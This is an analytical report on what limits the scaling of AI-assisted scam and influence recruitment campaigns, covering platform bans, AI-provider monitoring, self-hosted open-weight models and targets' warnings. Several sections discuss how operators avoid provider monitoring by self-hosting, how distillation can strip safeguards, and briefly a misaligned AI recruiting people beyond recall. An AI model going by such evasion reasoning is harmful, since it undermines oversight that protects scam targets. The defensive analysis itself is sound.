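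Network removal is a stronger reason to expect *k* to fall. Suppose the platform has a 1% chance of detecting each of a campaign's accounts this month, and can trace all the rest from any one of them. A network of 10 accounts then has a 90% chance of surviving the month, a network of 100 has a 37% chance, and a network of 1,000 has about one chance in 23,000.

In January 2026, after Indian agencies raised concerns, WhatsApp opened an investigation into "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police or court officials and demand money from people they threaten to arrest. A status report quoted by LawChakra describes the steps as finding initial signals, mapping the networks around them, acting against each whole network, and building automated defences from the findings. WhatsApp banned more than 9,400 accounts over 12 weeks. NDTV reports that many of the accounts targeting Indians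 operated from Southeast Asia, particularly Cambodia.

The agencies had flagged about 3,800 accounts. Only 17 of these had anything to do with digital arrest, according to minutes quoted in The Statesman's *WhatsApp blocks 9,400 accounts linked to ‘Digital Arrest’ scams*. Neither figure can be used to work out how many bans each flag led to, because WhatsApp also found accounts on its own. The case shows that a platform can ban many more accounts than people report to it, but not how much of the scam networks survived or whether the larger ones lost a greater share of their accounts.

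A large network's extra risk depends on whether the platform can connect its accounts. If it can't, each account carries only its own 1% risk. The savings that Maleki and colleagues describe may therefore add risk, since putting five accounts on one phone number is cheap but gives the platform an obvious link to trace.

Connecting accounts is harder when a campaign uses several services. Nix's *Meta disrupts millions of WhatsApp scam accounts as internet schemes rise* describes a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT to write a text message inviting people to a WhatsApp chat. The scammers quickly moved these people to Telegram and told them to like videos on TikTok. No single company could see the whole operation. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, disrupted it together with OpenAI, which could act against the ChatGPT accounts.

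The West African operation of October 2026 brought together 15 technology companies and law enforcement agencies from ten countries. Joint investigations are expensive, so they probably target large operations first. This would put each account in a large campaign at greater risk than an account in a small one, even if automated detection treated every account alike.

### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

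*The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (Berger and Perez, 2016) examines how repeated bans affect a group that wants recruits, using data from 2015, when Twitter was suspending Islamic State supporters. Berger and Perez followed a list of mostly English-speaking accounts that one supporter maintained so that others could find each other. They checked the list from June to October, and almost daily from 21 August to 21 September, when it usually held more than 1,000 accounts.

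From 25 August, an average of about 1.8% of the listed accounts disappeared each day, nearly all through suspension. The true rate was higher, because the checks missed some accounts that were opened and suspended between them. If every account had faced the same 1.8% daily risk, the average account would have lasted about 56 days. But active users seem to have faced a higher risk, and they would do most of the recruiting.

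The network neither collapsed nor grew. Average followers per account ranged from 327 to 480 over the study and settled at around 350. Tweets per day, averaged over each account's lifetime, fell from about 14.5 in June to 5.5 at the end. Berger and Perez would expect a group of active Twitter users to grow, whatever their interest. They attribute most of the shortfall to suspensions but say some of it could reflect declining support for the Islamic State.

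They also tested the common objection that bans are futile because people come back. They followed the four users who had returned most often under the same name across their successive accounts. All four lost followers and became less active over the period. Two later stayed online for several days without a new suspension but still didn't get near their earlier numbers. Supporters had organised ways to announce returning users and supply them with accounts, but these helped users get back online much more than they helped them regain followers.

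Berger and Perez write that the users or their followers may have become discouraged, or that the users may have become quieter to avoid another ban. Either would reduce a user's reach, they note. The study covered only four people and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how typical these losses were. The list was also flawed because it reflected its owner's tastes and included some accounts that opposed the Islamic State. Nobody counted recruits, and the numbers of followers and tweets may be a poor guide to how many people acted on what they read.

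Some Islamic State supporters moved to Telegram, which introduced public broadcast channels in September 2015. The group's official Arabic channel had over 16,000 followers by that November. After the Paris attacks that month, Telegram began blocking such channels and removed 78 within days. Supporters then relied more on private groups, which outsiders couldn't find by searching. Others tried to revive web forums, an older format. Their forum had 95 members before its public announcement in December and gained seven more in the next three weeks. By February it appeared to be offline.

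These alternatives kept committed supporters in touch but were bad places to meet anyone new. In one post, a Telegram user complained that hardly any of the general public would ever follow a channel there, and urged supporters to go back to Twitter and Facebook. Large platforms seem to have kept their appeal. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta removed about 9,000 assets belonging to a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on the company's services.

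Like the DDoS-for-hire sites, these Twitter users needed their audience to find them again. A campaign that messages strangers doesn't, so the Twitter evidence applies better to campaigns that build an audience or depend on a trusted persona. If those campaigns also attract more suspensions as they grow, they will start from a weaker position each time they return, and their yield will grow more slowly than their size.

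### Why removal totals say little

Meta publishes enormous removal figures. It took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centres in 2025, according to The Hacker News, and Nix reports that it banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scams in the first half of that year. In March 2026 it disabled over 150,000 accounts in an operation against scam centres in Southeast Asia. The West African operation in October removed more than 3.7 million accounts, Pages and Groups. In December, Meta announced that it had removed over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months, as reported in Nairametrics' *Meta removes 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in Nigeria, Côte d’Ivoire* (2026). (Sextortion means threatening to publish someone's intimate images unless they pay.)

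We can't tell from these totals how well the bans work, because we don't know how many accounts Meta missed. The 3.7 million accounts removed from the West African networks would be more than 90% of the networks' accounts if they had four million, but less than 10% if they had 40 million. The totals also count an account that never sent a message the same as one that contacted thousands of people. And they go up when scammers come back, since banning the same person ten times adds ten to the total.

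Removal totals can be misleading, since a rise may simply mean that people are creating more fake accounts. Meta's figures, which cover fake accounts of all kinds, show the problem. Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, yet Meta estimates that the fake share of Facebook's daily users rose from 4% to 5%. Earlier in the year, removals had fallen while the estimate stood at 4%, below the 5% that Meta had long reported, according to Social Media Today.

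Meta's "enforcement precision" averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This number can also mislead, because it measures the share of enforcement actions that were correct and doesn't count the violations Meta missed. A platform that removed one obvious scammer and left the rest alone would have 100% precision.

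Measuring how many fake accounts a platform misses requires knowing in advance which accounts are fake. Researchers for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence find this out by buying fake engagement themselves. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), they paid for likes, comments, shares, views and followers on posts they had created in autumn 2025, and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later they checked which accounts still existed.

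The Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of the fake accounts and X had removed 82%. YouTube and Bluesky had each removed 55%, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. The average for the seven platforms was 50.4%. The researchers then reported a sample of the fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of the sample within five days.

Accounts that sell likes don't message strangers, as recruiting accounts do, so they annoy fewer people and probably draw fewer reports. The five-week check is also weak evidence about *k*. On average, about three quarters of the purchased engagement arrived within 72 hours, so an account could deliver its engagement and still count as a successful removal a month later. Account prices didn't track enforcement very closely either. X removed far more fake accounts than TikTok did, yet a fake X account cost about one euro cent and a TikTok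 account about seven.

Comparing this experiment with its previous round comes closest to testing whether detection increases with scale. In 2024, platforms removed an average of only 15% of the fake accounts, and Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) suspected in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* that their test had escaped notice because it was small. The 2025 test used roughly 99,000 purchased likes, comments, shares and views, about four times the 24,000 used in 2024, and the removal rate more than tripled.

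That fits the idea that larger campaigns lose a larger share of their accounts, but it is weak evidence because the researchers used more vendors in 2025, added Bluesky and waited five weeks instead of four. VKontakte's removal rate rose from 2% to 96%, which looks like a change of policy, while TikTok's rose only from 3% to 4%. The vendors also had many other customers, so a platform that caught the accounts may have been reacting to a vendor's whole business, which could be far larger than the researchers' purchases.

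## Monitoring by AI providers and the effect of self-hosted open-weight models

Platforms see a campaign's accounts and sometimes its messages. An *AI provider*, the company that runs a model on its own servers, may also see the campaign's planning, because customers use the model to draft approaches, translate replies and write progress reports. A campaign can avoid this scrutiny by *self-hosting* an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The campaign runs the model on machines it controls, so the model's developer sees none of the prompts.

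### What a provider can see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a dating scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media advertisements led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to Telegram. There, automated messages and human scammers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks".

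The scammers advertised on the social network and held later conversations on Telegram, but they sent OpenAI material from every stage. They used ChatGPT to write the advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and compile daily reports on the victims, including estimates of how much they could take from each at the end. One user also told ChatGPT, while asking for tax advice, that they worked as a scammer.

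Filters that check one message at a time missed every scam conversation in Gressel and colleagues' test. A table that lists lonely men with a sum of money beside each name is easier to detect than those conversations.

A provider knows much less about what happens outside the chat window. The same OpenAI report describes accounts, probably Chinese, used to draft emails offering American officials and policy analysts paid consulting work. The emails were vague about the job but promised bonuses and rewards for referrals. OpenAI thought they resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach to a possible source, but it couldn't tell whether the emails had been sent or whether anyone had replied.

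Providers also have to rely on what operators claim about their own success. The dating scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI judged that they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it couldn't verify the scammers' figures.

### Refusals, bans and shared leads

A provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

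Banning the customer is a stronger response by an AI provider, but it leaves the campaign's fake profiles and unfinished conversations in place on other services. The operators can write their own replies or find another model. The ban would disrupt a fully automated campaign most, because it would stop sending messages until its operators connected a new model. By contrast, a ban by the platform hosting the conversation cuts the operators off from the person they were talking to.

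Providers and platforms can also share leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, banned the ChatGPT accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

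The scammers' messages suggest that they had interacted with hundreds of people by then, though not all would have paid. Monitoring eventually detected the network, but only with outside help and too late for some of the targets.

AI providers sometimes notice operations that others have missed. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed about 70 AI-powered fake news sites aimed at the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A fact-checker in Kinshasa said his organisation hadn't recognised the full extent of the operation, according to Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026).

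### A front organisation with real employees

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian campaign's operators ran a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, they hired researchers in Latin America under her name, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

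The operators also posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine, which they could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Lautman writes that, by the operators' own account, some schools complied and sent photographs.

Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. These reports discussed salaries, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the centre and weren't just working for it, according to *OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

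The documents were less reliable about results. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked the models to find incidents the operators could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. A count of recruits based on such documents might therefore be too high.

This case is good evidence that office work can expose a campaign, but it gives little reason to think that taking away the model would stop the recruiting. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by its employees, not AI-generated text. The people running the campaign were able to hire researchers under a false name, so they could presumably also write their own memos.

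### The argument that open-weight models remove the friction

The worry about open-weight models rests on a short argument:

1. Monitoring by providers stops a good deal of AI recruitment.
2. A campaign that hosts its own model avoids this monitoring.
3. Open-weight models are good enough to recruit people.
4. So the friction will disappear as campaigns switch to them.

Nobody knows how many recruitment attempts AI providers stop through monitoring. OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, but that number, like Meta's removal totals, excludes activity that went undetected. The published cases also aren't representative of the detected ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company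 has found, not as typical misuse.

Detection can also be slow. The Iranian campaign in OpenAI's October report placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under the names of seven fictitious journalists. It isn't clear when its operators began using ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have had less time than that to notice them. But a campaign that needs only one courier, and can expect to find one within a few thousand contacts, may well finish before anyone looks at its account.

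Larger campaigns probably run a greater risk of detection, if only because they have more workers asking for translations and reports. OpenAI's case reports don't show how much greater the risk is, which we would need to know to estimate how much monitoring changes the shape of the yield curve.

### Whether self-hosting avoids monitoring

It does, as long as everyone in the operation sticks to it. The developer of a self-hosted model can't read the prompts or close the account. The model may still refuse some requests, but whoever holds its parameters can retrain it. (Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is different, because that company could monitor its customers much as OpenAI does.)

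Some propagandists already run their own AI models. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, did so.

Operations often use several models, and the provider hosting one of them can learn about the rest. The user who asked about Takaichi described a programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenAI learned about this because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the programme's progress reports.

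OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-written social media posts and led to a fake think tank. Tom's Hardware adds that the think tank's articles didn't come from OpenAI's models. Most of the articles OpenAI sampled were copied from real academics' work.

A big staff makes such slips more likely. If each of 300 workers has a 1% chance of using a hosted model in a revealing way in a given month, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. An operation that employs hundreds of people therefore still faces some of the scale-dependent risk even if it self-hosts. The risk is much lower for a campaign that automates nearly everything and employs three people.

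### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through a provider. The agent that persuaded about half the participants in Gressel and colleagues' small trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2025. If the lag was similar then, open-weight models reached Claude 3.7 Sonnet's general capability around the middle of that year, though Epoch AI's estimate doesn't measure skill at recruiting.

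Evidence from propaganda suggests that recruiting doesn't require the best model available, which makes a four-month lag matter less. In one case in OpenAI's February 2026 report, a Russian-speaking user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI having written the text.

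Getting people to view a post is very different from recruiting them, and a weeks-long conversation requires a more capable model than a tweet does. But if reach is the main constraint, a campaign loses little by using a slightly weaker model. This supports the claim that open-weight models are good enough, but it also undermines the conclusion that they would remove the limits on recruitment, because downloading a model doesn't provide an audience of 600,000 followers.

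Providers might be able to lengthen the lag by hindering distillation, which some developers use to train new models on the answers of existing ones. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models. The company blames some of these attempts on DeepSeek, among others.

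OpenAI has tried to protect its models' internal reasoning, which is valuable training material. To test how much this helps, it trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the full reasoning and the other with only the summaries that users see. The copy trained on the full reasoning usually did better after initial training, but after further training it kept its lead only when given the most computing power tested. If persuasion works the same way, hiding a model's reasoning won't keep its abilities from spreading for long.

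### Why operators still use hosted models

Self-hosting takes money and some skill. If a hosted model costs one cent per contact and a suitable machine rents for a flat $5,000 a month, self-hosting is cheaper only above 500,000 contacts a month. These prices are invented, and running a small model on a computer the operators already own would cost much less.

Some operators might struggle to run a model themselves. The Cambodian dating scammers asked ChatGPT how to connect their software to OpenAI's models. The people behind the consulting emails described themselves as novice programmers and asked for simple instructions for installing a face-swapping program, which ChatGPT provided based on the program's public documentation. A chatbot could presumably help operators like these run a model too.

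Even operators with good alternatives sometimes choose American services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American technology policy. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so the users had to disguise their location. They could have used Chinese open-weight models instead, and OpenAI couldn't determine why they didn't.

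Such cases can't show how common the choice is, since OpenAI wouldn't have seen the groups that chose differently. Leaked files don't have this problem. Cybernews' *Leak reveals how former US marine tried to trick Claude* describes documents from the laptop of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who produces pro-Russian propaganda. He used Claude and Qwen. In one prompt he told Claude that his operation couldn't afford the 43,000 articles it was writing each month. They cost about $23,000 a month, or 53 cents each. Qwen can be downloaded or used as a hosted service, so his use of it doesn't prove that he ran a model himself.

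Dougan was still asking Claude for help even though he needed vast amounts of text and was short of money, which should make self-hosting attractive. His is only one case, but it suggests that not all campaigns will abandon hosted models as soon as they can. Campaigns that providers keep banning have the strongest reason to leave.

### What happens to the yield curve

The campaign described earlier gets one recruit per thousand contacts, and each contact has a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending it permanently. If half of this risk comes from its AI provider and half from platforms and the police, self-hosting reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000 per contact. The table also includes a self-hosted model that recruits 20% fewer people per contact.

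| Planned contacts | Expected recruits, hosted model | Self-hosted, equally good | Self-hosted, 20% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 43 | 63 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 100 | 80 |

Self-hosting doubles the number of recruits in the largest campaign but makes almost no difference in the smallest. With the worse model, it increases recruitment only for campaigns that plan more than about 51,000 contacts. Even with the better self-hosted model, going from 100,000 planned contacts to a million adds only 37 recruits, because platforms and the police can still end the campaign.

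If only the provider could have ended the campaign, self-hosting would have let the number of recruits grow in proportion to the number of contacts, reaching 1,000 recruits from a million contacts. Recruitment by a misaligned AI system might come closer to this case. A provider could permanently switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The owner of a machine running a copy can still shut down that copy.

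The table probably exaggerates what human operators would gain from self-hosting, because it treats a provider's ban as final. If they can switch to another model within a day, self-hosting only helps them avoid brief interruptions, and the curve keeps much the same shape unless bans become more frequent as the campaign grows.

The other frictions don't depend on who runs the model. WhatsApp can ban an account for sending too many messages, whether ChatGPT or a self-hosted model wrote them. A bank can stop a suspicious payment, a friend can warn the target, and a campaign can run out of willing people.

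The operation against Takaichi is the closest thing to a test, because it apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. The ChatGPT user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. OpenAI searched for what was left and found tweets that typically had no engagement and YouTube videos with at most four views, though it cautions that the removals probably hid part of the activity. The operators also claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support, but it is unclear how many agreed. The operation was mainly propaganda, so it is weak evidence of how many people a similar effort could have recruited, but working without ChatGPT did not stop platforms from removing its accounts.

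Self-hosting could indirectly weaken enforcement by platforms, because an AI provider that cannot see an operation has no leads to share with them. The effect is probably modest for a service like WhatsApp, which already finds most of the accounts it bans without recent reports from users. It could be larger for operations spread across several services, since the AI provider may be the only company that can see the whole operation.

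On this evidence, moving to self-hosted models would mostly raise the yield curve, especially for large campaigns. It would also straighten the curve somewhat if, as seems likely, providers catch a greater share of large campaigns than small ones. Yield would become linear only if no other friction removed a growing share of contacts as campaigns got larger.

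## Targets who report the recruiter and warn others

Anyone a campaign contacts may tell someone else about it. A man who gets a strange job offer might mention it to his sister, post a screenshot in a neighbourhood group, or report the sender to WhatsApp or the police. A larger campaign prompts more of these warnings, so more of the people it approaches later will already have heard about it.

A private warning reaches only a few people, but they know the person giving it. A post in a freelancers' forum can reach thousands, though many will scroll past. A report to a platform or the police doesn't directly warn other targets, and it reduces recruitment only if someone acts on it.

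People who refuse the recruiter far outnumber everyone else it reaches. In the hypothetical campaign that turns a million contacts into 1,000 recruits, 800,000 people get the message. Most of those who refuse have seen only an opening line and have little to pass on. People harmed by the campaign and recruits who change their minds know much more, but there are few of them. If three in eight of the 800,000 people who got the message each protected one friend, they would protect 300,000 other people. For the 1,000 recruits to protect as many, each would have to protect 300, which would probably take a public post.

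Who speaks up also depends on why people join. A courier who is happy with the fee has no reason to warn others, unlike someone who has lost their savings, so warnings about paid errands would have to come mostly from people who turned the work down.

### How warnings bend the curve

Suppose that each contact leads on average to *c* effective warnings, meaning warnings that make the person who hears them turn the recruiter down. The campaign can reach *N* people. Warnings spread at random, so some go to people who have already heard one. After *k* contacts, the share of people without a warning is about e^(−*ck*/*N*). At one recruit per thousand unwarned contacts, the marginal yield is then 0.001 × e^(−*ck*/*N*). Adding this up over *n* contacts and dividing by the linear forecast of 0.001*n* gives the share of the forecast that the campaign achieves:

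(1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*, where *x* = *cn*/*N*

Suppose *c* is 0.3, as it would be if one contact in ten told four people and three quarters of those warnings worked. With a million people in reach, a campaign of 100,000 contacts loses about 1.5% of its recruits. A campaign of a million contacts loses 14%, getting 864 recruits instead of 1,000. The elasticity of recruits with respect to contacts, *x*/(e^*x* − 1), is about 0.86 at that point, so 10% more contacts would bring about 8.6% more recruits. Even if the campaign kept approaching the same people, and nothing else lowered their chance of agreeing, it could never get more than about 3,300 recruits (0.001 × *N*/*c*).

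The loss depends on the ratio of contacts to reachable people, so a campaign in a small community meets resistance sooner. People in a close community, such as a union branch or a congregation, may also talk to each other more, which would raise *c*.

| People in reach | Effective warnings per contact | Contacts | Recruits lost to warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 14% |
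| 10,000 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 10,000 | 68% |

The close community in the last two rows reaches a 14% loss after 1,000 contacts, while the large population takes a thousand times as many. If the million people all belonged to communities like this one, the campaign would lose 68% of its recruits by contacting everybody.

In the formula, warnings travel instantly. A campaign that sends all its messages in one afternoon would finish before most people had told anyone, and would lose much less than the table suggests. But if recruitment takes weeks of conversation, as in romance baiting, a warning can reach the target while they are still deciding.

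### How often people speak up

Surveys cover people who lost money to scams much better than people who ignored them. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults about scams that hit their households in 2025. In 79% of cases the victim told at least one organisation, usually one that might return the money. Victims told a bank or other financial institution in 55% of cases and a payment app in 25%. They told state or local police in only 18% of cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement in 13%.

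Gallup asked each household only about the scam that cost it the most, which probably inflates these rates, because people report large losses more often. Victims reported 3% of scams that cost less than $125 to the federal authorities, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more.

Older surveys found much less reporting than Gallup's. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone beyond family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer, and fewer than 3% complained to any part of government. These surveys covered different kinds of fraud, so the gap doesn't show that people have become more willing to report. Marketplace (2025) cites a Pew survey in which roughly three quarters of people who had lost money to an online scam had not told law enforcement.

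Even a low reporting rate produces many reports if a campaign is large. If 3% of victims go to the authorities, a campaign with 10 victims has about a 26% chance of causing at least one report, while a campaign with 1,000 victims would cause 30 on average. Someone still has to notice that the 30 reports describe the same campaign. That is harder when victims report to their banks instead, because those reports usually don't reach the national systems that law enforcement uses to spot patterns, according to Gallup.

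Reporting by people who merely see a scam is far rarer per contact than per person. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance found that seven in ten New Zealand adults had reported a scam encounter at least once, but Netsafe's *New Zealand's Scam Epidemic* puts the average at 152 encounters per person per year. If those seven in ten each reported one encounter a year, about one encounter in 217 would be reported.

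Private conversations are harder to count. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) cites a poll in which 51% of American adults personally knew someone who had lost money to a scam. Many victims therefore tell somebody, or at least fail to keep it secret. But hearing that a cousin lost money is a much vaguer warning than hearing which messages to ignore, so we can't use this figure as a value for *c*.

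Mass messaging also reaches people whose job is to look for scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam operation, probably in Cambodia, that sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. If one person in 100,000 does this kind of work, a campaign of 10,000 contacts has about a 10% chance of reaching at least one of them, while a campaign of a million would reach ten on average.

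These rates probably overstate how often recruits would report an AI recruiter that pays them, because these recruits have lost no money for a bank to refund. It is harder to predict how often people who refuse would report the recruiter. More of them might go to the police about a request to set fire to a van than about a fake delivery notice.

### Whether warnings protect people

For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker website. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. Among people who had already heard of the particular scam, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't.

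Taken at face value, this means knowing about a scam prevents about three quarters of losses, which is the basis for the success rate in the example above. But the comparison mixes very different scams. Only 3% of people who reported a fake tax demand lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported an online purchase scam. If the scams people had heard of were mostly ones that seldom work, knowledge will look more protective than it is. Some victims may also have forgotten an earlier warning or preferred not to mention it.

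The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people who had used Scam Tracker, and fewer than 2% gave usable answers. Everyone in the survey had reported a scam, so the sample excludes people who don't report them.

More than 40% of respondents had learned about scams by word of mouth, and even more had learned about them from news stories. Talking also seems to help once a scam is under way. Among people who engaged with a scam, those who didn't discuss the offer with anyone were more likely to lose money, as were those who had nobody to discuss it with. Such conversations probably cause a recruiter a fixed loss of targets, except when the friend has already heard about the campaign.

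In the survey, 20% of the people who engaged said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to stop the scam, and 51% of those people kept their money. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, but about 57% of everyone who engaged kept their money, so people who received help did slightly worse than average. The help may still have worked, because bank tellers and cashiers usually step in when someone is about to pay, and by then the more doubtful targets have left. Measuring the effect of intervening would require comparing these people with others who got just as close to paying but whom no one tried to stop.

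An experiment with online workers comes closer to recruitment. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, an employer can refuse to pay and keep the work, so workers rate employers on a separate site called Turkopticon. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) tested how quickly 36 employers created for the experiment attracted real workers. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the experiment gave 12 of the employers good reputations, 12 bad ones and 12 none. Those with good reputations attracted work of the same quality twice as fast as those with bad reputations.

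These workers count as recruits because they carried out the task, and the researchers assigned the reputations themselves, so the difference can't be due to bad employers offering worse jobs. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the scam survey that strangers' warnings can reduce recruitment. However, praise may have attracted workers to the good employers, so warnings alone may have less effect than the twofold gap suggests. The bad employers still found workers, but more slowly. Workers could also look up an employer's ratings by name, which people can't do with a stranger who texts them.

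### Why people stay quiet

Shame is one reason victims don't speak up. DeLiema and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 47% of fraud victims blamed themselves. In their own survey, 43% of people who hadn't engaged with the scammer thought victims were gullible, as did 36% of those who had lost money. Victims may keep quiet if they expect their friends to call them gullible.

Recruits may also worry that they have broken the law themselves. A woman whom scammers had lured with a fake job as a secret shopper told Gallup she was afraid of being charged with a crime. She went to the police anyway, but they said they couldn't do very much. Other victims doubt that reporting would help. In cases that went unreported, 75% of respondents said the victim didn't think a report would help get the money back, and 64% said the victim didn't think it would stop future scams. Uncertainty about where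 to report played a part in 58% of cases.

Recruiters can ask for secrecy. DeLiema and colleagues describe scripts in which fraudsters tell targets to speak to no one and coach them on how to answer a suspicious bank teller. Recruiters can also explain a warning away. OpenAI reports that after WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups run by the Cambodian operation, the scammers told people a competitor had falsely reported them. A target who believes this may trust the next warning less.

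Isolation makes people easier to recruit and harder to warn. Victims in DeLiema and colleagues' survey scored modestly higher for loneliness than non-victims (4.5 against 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9), though losing money may have made some of them lonelier. If lonely people are more likely to say yes, the formula overstates the effect of warnings, because it assumes that warnings reach likely recruits as often as anyone else. If half of the people who would say yes never hear a warning, for example, warnings can prevent at most half of the campaign's recruitment.

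An AI can also write a different message to every person, which makes warnings less useful. A warning about a man who wants help with his visa doesn't help someone whose message is about a lost dog. If a campaign used ten unrelated stories equally often, and each warning protected people against only one of them, *c* would effectively fall from 0.3 to 0.03, and the loss at a million contacts would fall from 14% to 1.5%.

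More general warnings should hold up better, because the recruiter eventually has to ask for something. Someone who knows not to move money for strangers can refuse no matter what story the recruiter tells. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, 49% of people who never engaged said they knew about scammers' methods in general, compared with 25% of those who engaged but escaped. The second group most often explained their escape by saying that something had felt wrong.

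### Asking an AI for advice

People who have nobody to ask about a suspicious message, or are too embarrassed to ask, can now show it to a chatbot. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimates that they do this up to three times as often as people use it to run scams. It doesn't explain how it made the estimate. Three is the upper limit, and the company can't count scammers it fails to recognise or those who use other models.

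Even if people ask ChatGPT about scams three times as often as scammers use it, targets may check only a small share of scam messages. A scammer can use ChatGPT once to write a text and send it to 1,000 people. At three checks per use, only 0.3% of the recipients would have checked.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT correctly identified the scams in every operation its report covers. In the one example it gives, an investigator pasted in a screenshot of a scam text. A single text is an easier test than a conversation that stays friendly for weeks, the kind that moderation tools failed to detect in Gressel and colleagues' experiment. A target also has to be suspicious enough to ask. Word of mouth helps least when a target's messages are unlike anyone else's, but an AI adviser can still help if it recognises that the request is dangerous.

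If the same share of people check their messages with a chatbot at every campaign size, a campaign loses only a fixed share of its targets this way. That share would grow with the campaign if an AI provider could recognise a campaign from thousands of people asking about similar messages. OpenAI doesn't say that it does this.

### Decoys that waste a recruiter's contacts

Defenders can also give the recruiter false targets. Against a scammer, for example, an AI decoy poses as a potential victim, keeps the scammer talking and tries to learn which bank accounts the scam uses. These are often "mule" accounts, which belong to people the scammers have recruited, for instance through fake job offers. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models this contest mathematically. In the model, the scammer can't tell whether it is talking to a person or a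 decoy, and after each message it updates its estimate and decides whether to continue.

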